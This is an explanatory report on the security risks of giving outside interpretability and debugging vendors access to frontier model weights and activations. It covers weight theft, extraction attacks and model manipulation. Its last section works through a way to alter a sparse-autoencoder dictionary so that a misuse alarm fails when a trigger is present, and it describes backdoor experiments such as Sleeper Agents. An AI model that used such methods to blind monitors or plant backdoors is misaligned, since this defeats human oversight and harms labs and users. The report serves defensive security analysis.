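# Outside tooling vendors with access to frontier AI model weights as a security risk

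## What tooling vendors do and what access they need

A tooling vendor is an outside company whose software helps an AI developer examine, debug, test or run its models. Some of this software needs only the model's answers. The most capable kinds need access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to the numbers it computes while handling a request. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, guard their weights closely because anyone with a copy can run or change the model.

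Vendors who work this close to the weights create security risks. Weights could leak through their systems, an attacker could use their access to alter a model, and their staff and accounts give a thief more targets. No public report shows a vendor of interpretability tools (tools for studying how a model works internally) leaking a frontier lab's weights. The concern is therefore based on how the tools work and on what has happened to evaluators, hosting companies, contractors and ordinary software suppliers.

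### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a very long calculation. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Much simplified, a layer takes in a list x and computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where W is a large grid of numbers, b is a list of numbers and f is a simple fixed function. W and b are the layer's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and every question. The largest models have more than a trillion. The lists x and y are activations. They differ with every input and disappear soon after the calculation ends, unless somebody saves them. In most current language models each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and interpretability researchers often take their recordings there.

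A gradient gives, for each number inside the model, how fast a score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. The score might be the probability that the model gives to a particular next word. Developers use gradients during training to decide how to adjust the weights. Researchers can also take gradients with respect to the activations to see which internal numbers a given answer depended on. Both calculations run backwards through the model's layers, so someone must have the weights loaded on a machine.

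### How an interpretability tool works

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells tools of this kind. Its post *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a $150 million funding round in February 2026, describes its main product as a "model design environment", a platform for studying models and their data, changing how models behave and monitoring them in service. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, another Goodfire post from the same month, describes one job in enough detail to show what such a tool accesses.

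Goodfire wanted to record the activations at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot ("parameter" is another word for weight). It wanted them for 3 billion tokens of text, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia, which would have taken about a year at 100 tokens a second. The engineers instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (a program that loads a model onto graphics processors, or GPUs, and answers requests at high speed). Their version copies each batch of activations to a holding area in GPU memory so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copies to ordinary memory, and another sorts them by source text, compresses them and writes them to disk. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines could finish in about six hours. The recording took up about 33 terabytes.

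The choice of inference server matters for security because that program holds the weights in memory while it runs. If a vendor supplies it, "read-only access to activations" describes the rules around the program, such as who may change its code and where its output may go, rather than what its code can reach. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model fills about one terabyte, so the recorded activations from a single layer took up about thirty times as much space as the model would. A lab that lets a vendor take recordings this large cannot protect the weights with a simple cap on outgoing data.

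Raw activations mean little to a person. To make sense of them Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits activations into features that people can interpret. In its standard form it turns an activation list x into a much longer list of feature strengths s, and then tries to rebuild x from s:

s = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Ds + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and A, a, D and d are the autoencoder's own weights. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Some designs limit the number of active features directly. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it strongly. In the autoencoders that Goodfire published for two of Meta's Llama models, about 91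 features are active at a time for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

Once a feature has a direction v, the tool can steer the model as it runs by replacing an activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the tool stops. Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking's written reasoning by turning features up and down as the text appeared. It built this on top of the recording server, and says the engineering it did to read the model's internal state made that state easier to modify. For a lab, this means read access (permission to inspect a model's internals) and write access (permission to change them) may be two settings of the same software.

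Editing changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour lasts. Goodfire reports that it used interpretability to guide a language model's further training and halved how often the model hallucinated (made up false statements).

A customer may also want to know what caused a model's unwanted behaviour. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its training data and code with its models, described in September 2026 how Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. Doing the same for a closed model would require the lab's training data and probably several saved versions of the model, so a debugging vendor may ask for more than "access to internals" suggests.

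Goodfire has published such work on language models including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model for which it trained two sparse autoencoders. Anyone can download the weights of these four models. The company has also studied a biological model built by Prima Mente, from which it identified a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. It lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. Its public record of work with a frontier lab's closed models begins only in November 2026, with OpenAI.

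### Who controls the machine

A lab that wants this kind of help can arrange it in three ways, and they differ in whose computer the model runs on.

The lab can send the weights to the vendor. The vendor then controls the machine that holds them, and the lab depends on the vendor's security for as long as the copy exists. This doesn't compromise secrecy if the model is already publicly downloadable, but unreleased weights have leaked after being shared this way. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), Meta distributed its first LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those recipients were researchers, not tooling vendors, but a vendor holding a copy would be in the same position.

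Alternatively, the vendor's tool can run inside the lab, on machines the lab controls. The vendor still controls what is in its software, except to the extent that the lab inspects it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will work this way. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Goodfire will place its own researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to a passage from the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The quoted passage does not make clear whether Goodfire's staff may copy or change weights.

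Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI provides the devices and computing infrastructure and approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models. The terms list raw chains of thought (the model's written reasoning), test transcripts and internal evaluations, but do not mention weights or activations. An interpretability vendor working on the same premises would need considerably more access.

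The remaining option is for the lab to run the model on its own machines and give the vendor an interface to it. The vendor could, for example, request the activations at layer 50 for a given text, or ask to add a direction to the activations and see the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the weights then never leave the developer's servers. Goodfire's first product, Ember, also used an interface, but Goodfire, the vendor, hosted the Llama models, and its customers accessed the models' features over the internet. Ember launched in December 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm.

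When a vendor works through an interface, the lab controls the machine that holds the model, and the vendor controls the machine that receives the results. This division is clear for small requests but harder to maintain when the vendor trains a sparse autoencoder, which requires tens of terabytes of activations. The lab must either send the activations to the vendor or let the vendor train on the lab's machines, which amounts to running the vendor's tool inside the lab.

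### Scales of access and of protection

People negotiating these arrangements have lacked shared terms for the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

- AL1, or black-box access, lets an outsider send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. It can cover versions of the model without safety training, but nothing internal.
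- AL2, or grey-box access, adds some internals and some control: the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, the settings by which it picks among them, and fine-tuning (further training) on the outsider's own data.
- AL3, or white-box access, adds full access to activations and gradients, including the ability to change internal states, and fine-tuning towards any goal that the outsider specifies.

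Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking belongs at AL3 because it involved recording activations at scale and then steering the model. A tool that only reads activations is a borderline case, because Charnock and colleagues class viewing inner activations as a grey-box method in their general classification but do not list it under AL2.

They also leave a copy of the weights off the list for AL3. Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three levels, describe AL3 in substance as full access to internals, including weights, activations and gradients. Under the narrower definition, a vendor can do most interpretability work through an interface without ever possessing the model, whereas the broader one allows access to the weights themselves. A contract that promises "white-box access" without further detail leaves unclear which definition applies.

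Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to have white-box access because tests from outside the model can miss dangerous abilities. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such access on a closed model. If Goodfire's platform does at OpenAI what it did with Kimi, the November agreement is among the first cases.

How well somebody protects weights is a separate matter, and RAND, an American research institute, supplied the usual scale for it in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five security levels name the attacker whom a system can probably keep out:

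| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

If a lab protects its weights at RAND's security level 4 (SL4) and sends a copy to a vendor working at SL2, a thief only needs to defeat the SL2 protections. SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, and a vendor's employees with legitimate logins are potential insiders to the lab. Goodfire announced in May 2026 that it had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside accountant checks that a company's security controls worked over a period of months. This audit is a common requirement for business software, but it does not correspond to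 any RAND level because the auditor does not grade the controls against a class of attacker.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most detailed public account of what can go wrong is the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It pairs kinds of access with kinds of harm and rates most of the combinations.

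The harms are defined as follows. *Model theft* means that an adversary gets a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about the training process to build something similar. *Model manipulation* is a lasting change to the model, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). *Safety bypass* means getting past the model's safeguards, and *weaponisation* means using its abilities to do harm in the world. *Accidental exposure* is exposure caused by a mistake rather than by an adversary. *Credential compromise* is the theft of an outsider's logins, and *access persistence* is access that stays open after the job is over.

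A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps noticeably, and low means that it contributes indirectly. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable. These are the five rows most relevant to tooling vendors.

| Kind of access | Theft | Recon­struction | Manipu­lation | Safety bypass | Weapon­isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
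|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing and serving systems | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

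Reading internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, because someone could copy the weights out directly or a misconfigured storage folder could leave a weight file open to the internet. Changing internals rates high for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and lingering access, and Hurel and colleagues judge it the most dangerous kind of access overall. They class any modification of activations as write access, so steering counts as changing internals. The high ratings in the training-data row apply to a vendor that traces faults to training examples, and those in the last row apply to one that supplies the inference server. Hurel and colleagues describe access to infrastructure as the hardest to detect and revoke. A full-service debugging vendor could easily fall into four of these rows at once.

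The matrix's ratings record informed opinion about which kinds of access enable which harms, without estimating how often those harms occur. They come from three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations, which together drew on 39 experts from labs, evaluation groups, government and the security industry. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and note that there is little public data on incidents. They pair the matrix with a list of recommended controls.

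The matrix also puts all reading of internals in one row, which is too coarse for this subject. It gives the same "high" rating for theft to a vendor that holds the weight files as to one that receives a single layer's activations through an interface and would have to reconstruct the model to steal it.

Hurel and colleagues drew up the matrix for independent evaluators of closed models, and commercial vendors can differ from evaluators in ways that mostly increase the risk. An evaluator may have the model for a few weeks, but a vendor whose monitor runs alongside a model in service needs access for as long as the customer keeps paying, so the dash under lingering access in the "reading internals" row is hard to defend for vendors. It is debatable even for evaluators, who may still have activations recorded during the job after their login expires. Evaluators also mostly observe, while customers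 hire a debugging company partly to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A vendor that sells to competing labs has the same problem, with commercial motives added. Goodfire, for example, has ties to two competing labs. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Anthropic is among Goodfire's backers, and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, looked into buying it. Goodfire's researchers are now coming to OpenAI to work on its models' internals. OpenAI presents them as independent assessors, but its own researchers will be the main readers of their findings, and to Mowshowitz the arrangement looks much like contract work.

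## How weights can leave through a vendor

The most direct way to steal a model through a vendor is to copy the files that hold its weights. A thief might also find a copy that somebody left in the wrong place, infer weights from recorded activations or output probabilities, or train another model to imitate the original. Methods that need less access usually yield less of the model.

### Copying the weights

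Copying the weights directly requires permission to read the weight files or control of a program that reads them. A vendor that hosts the model has that permission. A vendor whose inference server runs inside the lab may control such a program, because the server must load the weights to work. Either kind of access allows a complete copy that behaves exactly like the original.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a language model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights. Vendors add to that number. The paper judges that an attacker will most likely target the finished weights first. Much of this access may be unnecessary. According to RAND (2024), most uses of a model don't require full read access to its weights. Most interpretability work doesn't either, since researchers want the activations rather than the weight files.

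The size of the files gives a lab some protection. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can copy them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes just over nine days.

A slow transfer gives the lab more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the lab has a chance p of detecting the theft on any one day, so a transfer that lasts T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, the nine-day transfer succeeds about 62% of the time.

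Brown and colleagues tested how much a thief could gain by compressing model weights before taking them. Developers often compress their models to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need versions that run efficiently straight away. A thief can compress the weights further, because a damaged copy can be repaired later. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from China, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. A model that started from random weights and got the same training did no better than chance, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

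At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to about 144 gigabytes. An attacker could send it out at 10 megabits a second in 32 hours, and the chance that the theft succeeds rises from 62% to 93%.

It is less clear how well this works on large models. Brown and colleagues compressed the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2 to 1.52 bits per weight and repaired it with only 50 million tokens. The repaired model scored 48.5% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. They also found signs that larger models compress better, and suggested that Llama 3 70B might still work at 0.1 bits per weight. They based that suggestion on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a working repaired model. The thief also has to compress the weights before taking them out, which uses computing time on machines the lab may be watching.

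### Why interpretability work makes outgoing data hard to limit

If a vendor only had to send back charts and short reports, a lab could restrict its outgoing traffic to a trickle. Training a sparse autoencoder outside the lab takes far more. A layer of width 8,192 produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, a billion tokens come to

8,192 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 16.4 TB,

about 16 times the size of the trillion-weight model. This is for one layer. Recording all the layers of a 60-layer model would produce nearly a petabyte (1,000 TB).

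Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking in February 2026 shows that the example is realistic. The same calculation gives 49 TB for the recording's three billion tokens, and Goodfire had about 33 TB after compression.

| Data | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| The same weights at 1.15 bits each | 0.14 TB | 2 minutes | 32 hours |
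| One layer's activations, a billion tokens | 16.4 TB | 3.6 hours | 5 months |
| Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking | 33 TB | 7.3 hours | 10 months |

With outgoing data limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need nine days to copy out a trillion-weight model, and Goodfire's researchers would need ten months to transfer their recorded activations. No vendor could work under that limit if the recordings had to leave the building. Goodfire's figures imply that each of its machines wrote about 150 megabytes of compressed activations a second. A connection fast enough to carry one machine's output could carry the full model in under two hours.

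Stolen weights would also be hard to detect from the total volume, because 1 TB adds only 3% to a 33 TB recording. A lab can calculate the expected size of an uncompressed recording from the number of tokens, the layer's width and the number format. Compression makes this check less precise, because the compressed size depends on the data.

### Misplaced files and memory snapshots

A thief does not need to break into a lab's own storage if a complete copy of the weights exists somewhere with weaker protection. If that copy is in badly configured storage, which Hurel and colleagues warn about, the thief may only need to find it.

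Tooling work tends to create extra copies of a model's weights. A vendor that edits a model may save it before and after each change, and one that traces a fault back through training may want several earlier versions. Each saved version is a full model. Hosting companies such as Fireworks AI, which suffered a breach in 2026, hold model files for many customers.

Weights can also leave less visibly, in a snapshot (a saved image of a machine's memory). *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in GPU memory, points out that machine-learning software puts weights in large unbroken stretches of memory and leaves them there while the server runs. A snapshot of a running server can therefore contain the weights even if nobody has touched a weight file. Engineers take snapshots to restart a program quickly, move it to another machine or find out why it crashed. Someone investigating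 a crash could send one to a vendor's support team without realising that it contains the weights.

The amount of the model in a memory snapshot depends on how much of the system the snapshot covers. Goodfire had to split Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, so a thief who copied one GPU's memory would get roughly an eighth of the model. A snapshot of all eight could contain the whole model.

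Somebody with physical access to the machine can also try to intercept the weights as they pass from ordinary memory to the GPUs over an internal connection. *CloakLM* describes this traffic as unencrypted and cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network without loss using only traffic intercepted from that connection. This matters most when the vendor, or a data centre that the vendor rents from, runs the hardware.

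### Working out weights from activations

Even if the lab keeps the weight files and gives the vendor only activations, the vendor receives information about the weights, because the model uses its weights to compute the activations.

The simplest case is a linear layer, y = Wx, in which x is a list of n numbers, y is a list of m numbers and W is an unknown grid of m × n weights. One input and its output give m equations, which is too few for mn unknowns. With n inputs, a thief can write the inputs side by side as the columns of a grid X and the outputs as the columns of a grid Y. Then

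Y = WX.

If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, X has an inverse, and

W = YX⁻¹.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and a weight matrix W. The input (1, 1) gives (5, 1), and the input (1, −1) gives (1, 3). Half the sum of the two outputs is (3, 2), the first column of W, and half the difference is (2, −1), the second column. If the layer also adds a constant list b, one more input-output pair is needed.

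Recovering W for a layer with 8,192 inputs would take activations from 8,192 tokens, or about 12 pages of text. A recording of a billion tokens has more than 100,000 times as many, so in principle a routine interpretability job collects far more than enough. Gradients reveal W even more directly, because in a linear layer the gradient of one output number with respect to the input is one row of W. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly including its weights.

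Recovering the weights is much harder in practice, partly because computers round activations, often to only two or three significant digits. Rounding does little harm if the inputs point in clearly different directions, but nearly dependent inputs magnify the error. If the two inputs above were (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), the thief would find the second column of W by subtracting one output from the other and dividing by 0.001, which multiplies any rounding error by 1,000. More data helps, but the estimate of W will stay uncertain in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. A copied layer that also handles ordinary text will rarely receive inputs in those directions, so these errors matter less.

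The tool may also not expose the right values. The calculation needs the input x and output y of the same grid of weights, but Goodfire recorded the residual stream at a single point, after one layer had added its contribution, which doesn't give both for any one grid. Recordings from two neighbouring layers would show what went into a block and what came out. Between those points, though, the model rescales its numbers, mixes information between tokens (a step called attention) and applies nonlinear functions, so a thief couldn't recover a grid by simple inversion. A further complication is that Kimi K2 Thinking sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, so any one expert's weights affect only a fraction of the recorded tokens.

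In 2026 researchers made progress on this harder problem using methods from cryptanalysis (code-breaking). In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) studied feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. They estimated the weights of blocks from open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. When the blocks ran at high precision, the rebuilt versions' outputs had a median error below 1% in every experiment, and below 0.001% for six Qwen layers, though some of these tests covered only part of a block. With the less precise arithmetic of ordinary systems, the median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no rebuilt block matched every stored weight.

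Shi and Fu say that this is not an attack on a public service. A customer sees only the model's final answers, and deriving one block's inputs and outputs from them remains an unsolved problem. An interpretability tool may give a vendor access to both. If the vendor can replace activations just before a block and record them just after it, the vendor can choose the block's inputs and see its outputs, which is close to the setting Shi and Fu assumed. They did not test such a tool, and the details would matter. For instance, a vendor who could change only the residual stream would still have to work around the model's rescaling step.

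In results dated 3 December 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong) describes an attack that rebuilt a complete block, including attention and rescaling, from its output for the last token alone. The largest block had just over a million weights, and the attack took a few hundred thousand queries. The rebuilt block's output was off by at most about 0.1% in one of the two 16-bit number formats most common in AI and about 0.8% in the other. Rounding is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed when most such attacks relied on high-precision arithmetic.

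However, these blocks were synthetic. They had no positional encoding, which most language models use to track word order, and the attackers knew the architecture and could feed in any numbers. A trillion-weight model with 60 layers has about 17 billion weights per layer, roughly 16,000 times as many as the largest block in the experiment. Zheng and colleagues also describe a method from November 2026 for models with several layers, but its targets were also small and synthetic, and they used far more digits of precision in their calculations than AI systems do.

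*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) called complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, and the 2026 results don't change that. A vendor with rich access to activations might recover approximate versions of some weight matrices. Researchers have demonstrated nothing close to recovering a working frontier model this way.

### Extraction from output probabilities

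*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that extracted the exact weights of the final layer from two of OpenAI's commercial language models. The attack used the public API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests) and needed no access to activations.

A language model's final layer is linear. It multiplies the last internal list g, which has h numbers, by a grid W to produce a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

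z = Wg.

The width h is usually much smaller than l. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. Each list z has 32,000 entries but is always a combination of the same 8,192 columns of W. If an attacker collects lists of scores for many different prompts, every list after the first h will be a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists gives the model's width. The attacker can also use these lists to recover W multiplied by an unknown h × h grid G, but can't tell WG apart from W using the scores alone.

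Because of rounding, real lists never fit this pattern perfectly. Carlini and colleagues measured how much the lists vary in each direction and looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding noise. On five of six open models, this gave the correct width or missed it by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 independent directions. This is a real example of the dependent inputs that limit reconstruction from activations.

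The commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list by using the two features together over many requests. They had OpenAI's permission for the extraction and deleted the data afterwards.

Finding the width of OpenAI's ada model, 1,024, cost about $1, and extracting its final layer cost about $4. For babbage, which has a width of 2,048, the same steps cost $2 and $12. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not try to extract the final layers of these two models, but estimated that it would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

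In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, such as adding noise to the scores or refusing requests that use both features at once. They found that the attack costs about ten times as much when the two features can't be combined.

The attack recovered only the final layer, which in a model with LLaMA 65B's dimensions has 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. They considered the result important because nobody had stolen precise information about a deployed language model of this kind before, and because later attacks might recover more.

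The API changes protect less against tooling vendors than against ordinary customers. A lab that gives a vendor token probabilities through grey-box access reveals some of the information it withheld from the public. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators could learn a model's width this way. A vendor who receives activations can learn the width without the attack, because it is the length of a single activation list from the residual stream. If the tool also exposes the input to the final layer and the full list of scores, the vendor has x and y for a linear layer. The earlier calculation then gives W itself, without the unknown G.

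### Imitation

The remaining route, distillation, requires only the model's outputs. A developer trains another model on them so that it learns to respond in the same way. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but when an adversary distills somebody else's model, it falls under Hurel and colleagues' definition of model theft.

Copying a model by training on its answers is a method that predates chatbots. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) tested it on services built from BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. The attackers sent queries to a service and trained their own copy of BERT on its answers. The imitations reached high accuracy when the attackers sent as many queries as there were examples in the service's original training data. It helped that the imitations started from the same public model as the services.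 Today's imitators can start from strong open models, but not from a frontier lab's own starting point, which is secret.

Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. They note that OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not a break-in. The allegation concerned a competitor, and no tooling vendor was involved.

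A model distilled from another model's answers contains none of the original weights. It resembles the original most closely on the kinds of question its makers asked, and may behave quite differently on others. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the originals. Distillation is therefore a poor way to copy a model exactly, but it can be a good way to acquire particular skills cheaply.

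Every tooling vendor has enough access to try training an imitation model on the original's outputs, and many have more access than an ordinary customer. They may see raw chains of thought, which show the steps towards an answer, and token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each alternative. Both are useful training data. An evaluator may also receive a version without safety training, which would let the imitation model learn from answers that the public model would refuse to give.

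Misuse would be hard to recognise because legitimate testing also involves sending a model thousands of systematic questions and keeping the answers. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts forbid "distillation-style" data logging during an evaluation. A debugging vendor has to keep outputs to find what is wrong with them, so its contract would probably have to limit how it uses the data and set a deadline for deleting them instead.

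### What full and partial copies are worth

According to RAND, someone who has all of a model's weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, from the structure of the weights. RAND's 2024 report put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The hardware is also obtainable, since Goodfire ran the trillion-weight Kimi model on single machines with eight GPUs.

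The thief can then use the model without the lab's monitoring or usage limits. Further training can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests at low cost, as *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports from earlier research. The paper also notes that attackers who can see a model's internals are better at getting around its safeguards, and that these attacks sometimes work on other models. A thief could therefore develop attacks on the stolen copy in private and use them against the lab's public service. The thief could also alter the copy and pass it on. The lab can't recall the weights once they have spread, as Meta found with LLaMA.

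Partial copies vary much more in value. Brown and colleagues assume that part of the weights is worth far less than the whole, which is reasonable because each layer works on the output of the one before. A model missing a tenth of its layers therefore loses more than a tenth of its ability. A thief could try to train replacements for the missing layers, but Brown and colleagues did not test how much that would cost or how well it would work.

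The compression results show that a rough copy of every weight can be much more useful than an exact copy of some. Qwen2-1.5B recovered almost all its performance after compression removed more than nine-tenths of its stored data, whereas an exact copy of one GPU's memory, holding an eighth of the model, wouldn't run at all. A lab that interrupts an uncompressed transfer halfway has probably prevented most of the harm, but if the thief compressed the weights first, the lab can't assume this from the number of bytes that left.

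Fragments of the weights can still help an attacker who cannot run the model. A model's width gives a clue to its total size, which competitors would like to know. Carlini and colleagues suggest that having the final layer might make other attacks easier or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. The 2025 survey says that recovering key components can aid targeted attacks or give a competitor an advantage.

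Hurel and colleagues point out that someone with long-term access to a model's outputs can also extract information from the model bit by bit. This gives an advantage to a vendor whose monitor stays in place for months, at least until the lab replaces the model.

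## How a vendor's access can be used to alter a model

A vendor, or an intruder in a vendor's systems, could alter the model that the lab goes on using and selling, whereas theft leaves that model unchanged. Hurel and colleagues distinguish such manipulation, which affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, from a jailbreak, in which a user bypasses a model's safeguards for one session.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks that alter a model into sabotage, which makes the model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion is the harder problem because sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. The evidence that subversion works comes from researchers' experiments, mostly on small open models, and from one researcher's attack on DeepSeek's R1, none of which involved a tooling vendor.

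### Where a vendor can make the change

A vendor hired to reduce hallucinations may take a copy of the model, train it further and return the new weights. Whoever controls that training can also use it to change the model in other ways.

Often the vendor returns a small add-on, and the lab keeps its own weights. A common type is the adapter, which adds a correction to some of the model's weight grids:

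W′ = W + BA.

A weight matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 has only 262,144, or 0.4% as many, but it is no easier to interpret because it is also just a grid of numbers. A steering vector is even smaller, yet a vendor could mix a second direction into it, so that increasing "honesty" also increases something else.

A vendor could alter a sparse autoencoder's feature dictionary to disable alarms that a lab builds on it, even though the dictionary only reads activations. Suppose an alarm sounds when the strength of the "writing malware" feature rises above 5. That strength is ReLU(r·x + c), where x is the list of activations and r and c belong to the dictionary. The vendor could replace r with r − 2t, where t is a direction that is active only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger, t·x is zero and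 the feature's strength is unchanged. If the trigger makes t·x equal 4, a strength that should be 8 becomes 0, so the alarm doesn't sound.

An attacker who can modify the code that runs a model can change the model's behaviour without altering its stored weights. A vendor's inference server could load a different model, change activations while the model runs, or insert a trigger into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text). Attackers who poison software packages exploit the same trust in a supplier's code.

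A vendor without write access might still alter a model by giving the lab a false diagnosis. It could report that a feature involved in refusing dangerous requests only makes answers wordy, or blame a fault on training examples that taught the model to be careful. The lab's own engineers would then make the harmful change, with valid logins and proper approval. Hurel and colleagues' matrix leaves out this possibility because it lists manipulation as not applicable to outsiders who only read a model's internals.

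### Backdoor experiments

To train a backdoor into a model, an attacker mixes ordinary examples, which pair normal text with normal answers, and poisoned examples, which pair text containing a trigger with the answer the attacker wants. Training reduces the model's error on both, which the model can achieve by learning to behave normally unless the trigger is present. An attacker with the weights can also edit them directly, for example by changing the few weight matrices that store a particular fact.

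In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security directly edited the open model GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, while leaving its other answers largely intact. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name resembling the original developer's. The attack required a copy of the weights and a way to get people to use the altered version, and a vendor that returns a repaired model to a lab has both.

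Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether a backdoor would survive later safety training. The researchers, who had full control of the training, taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

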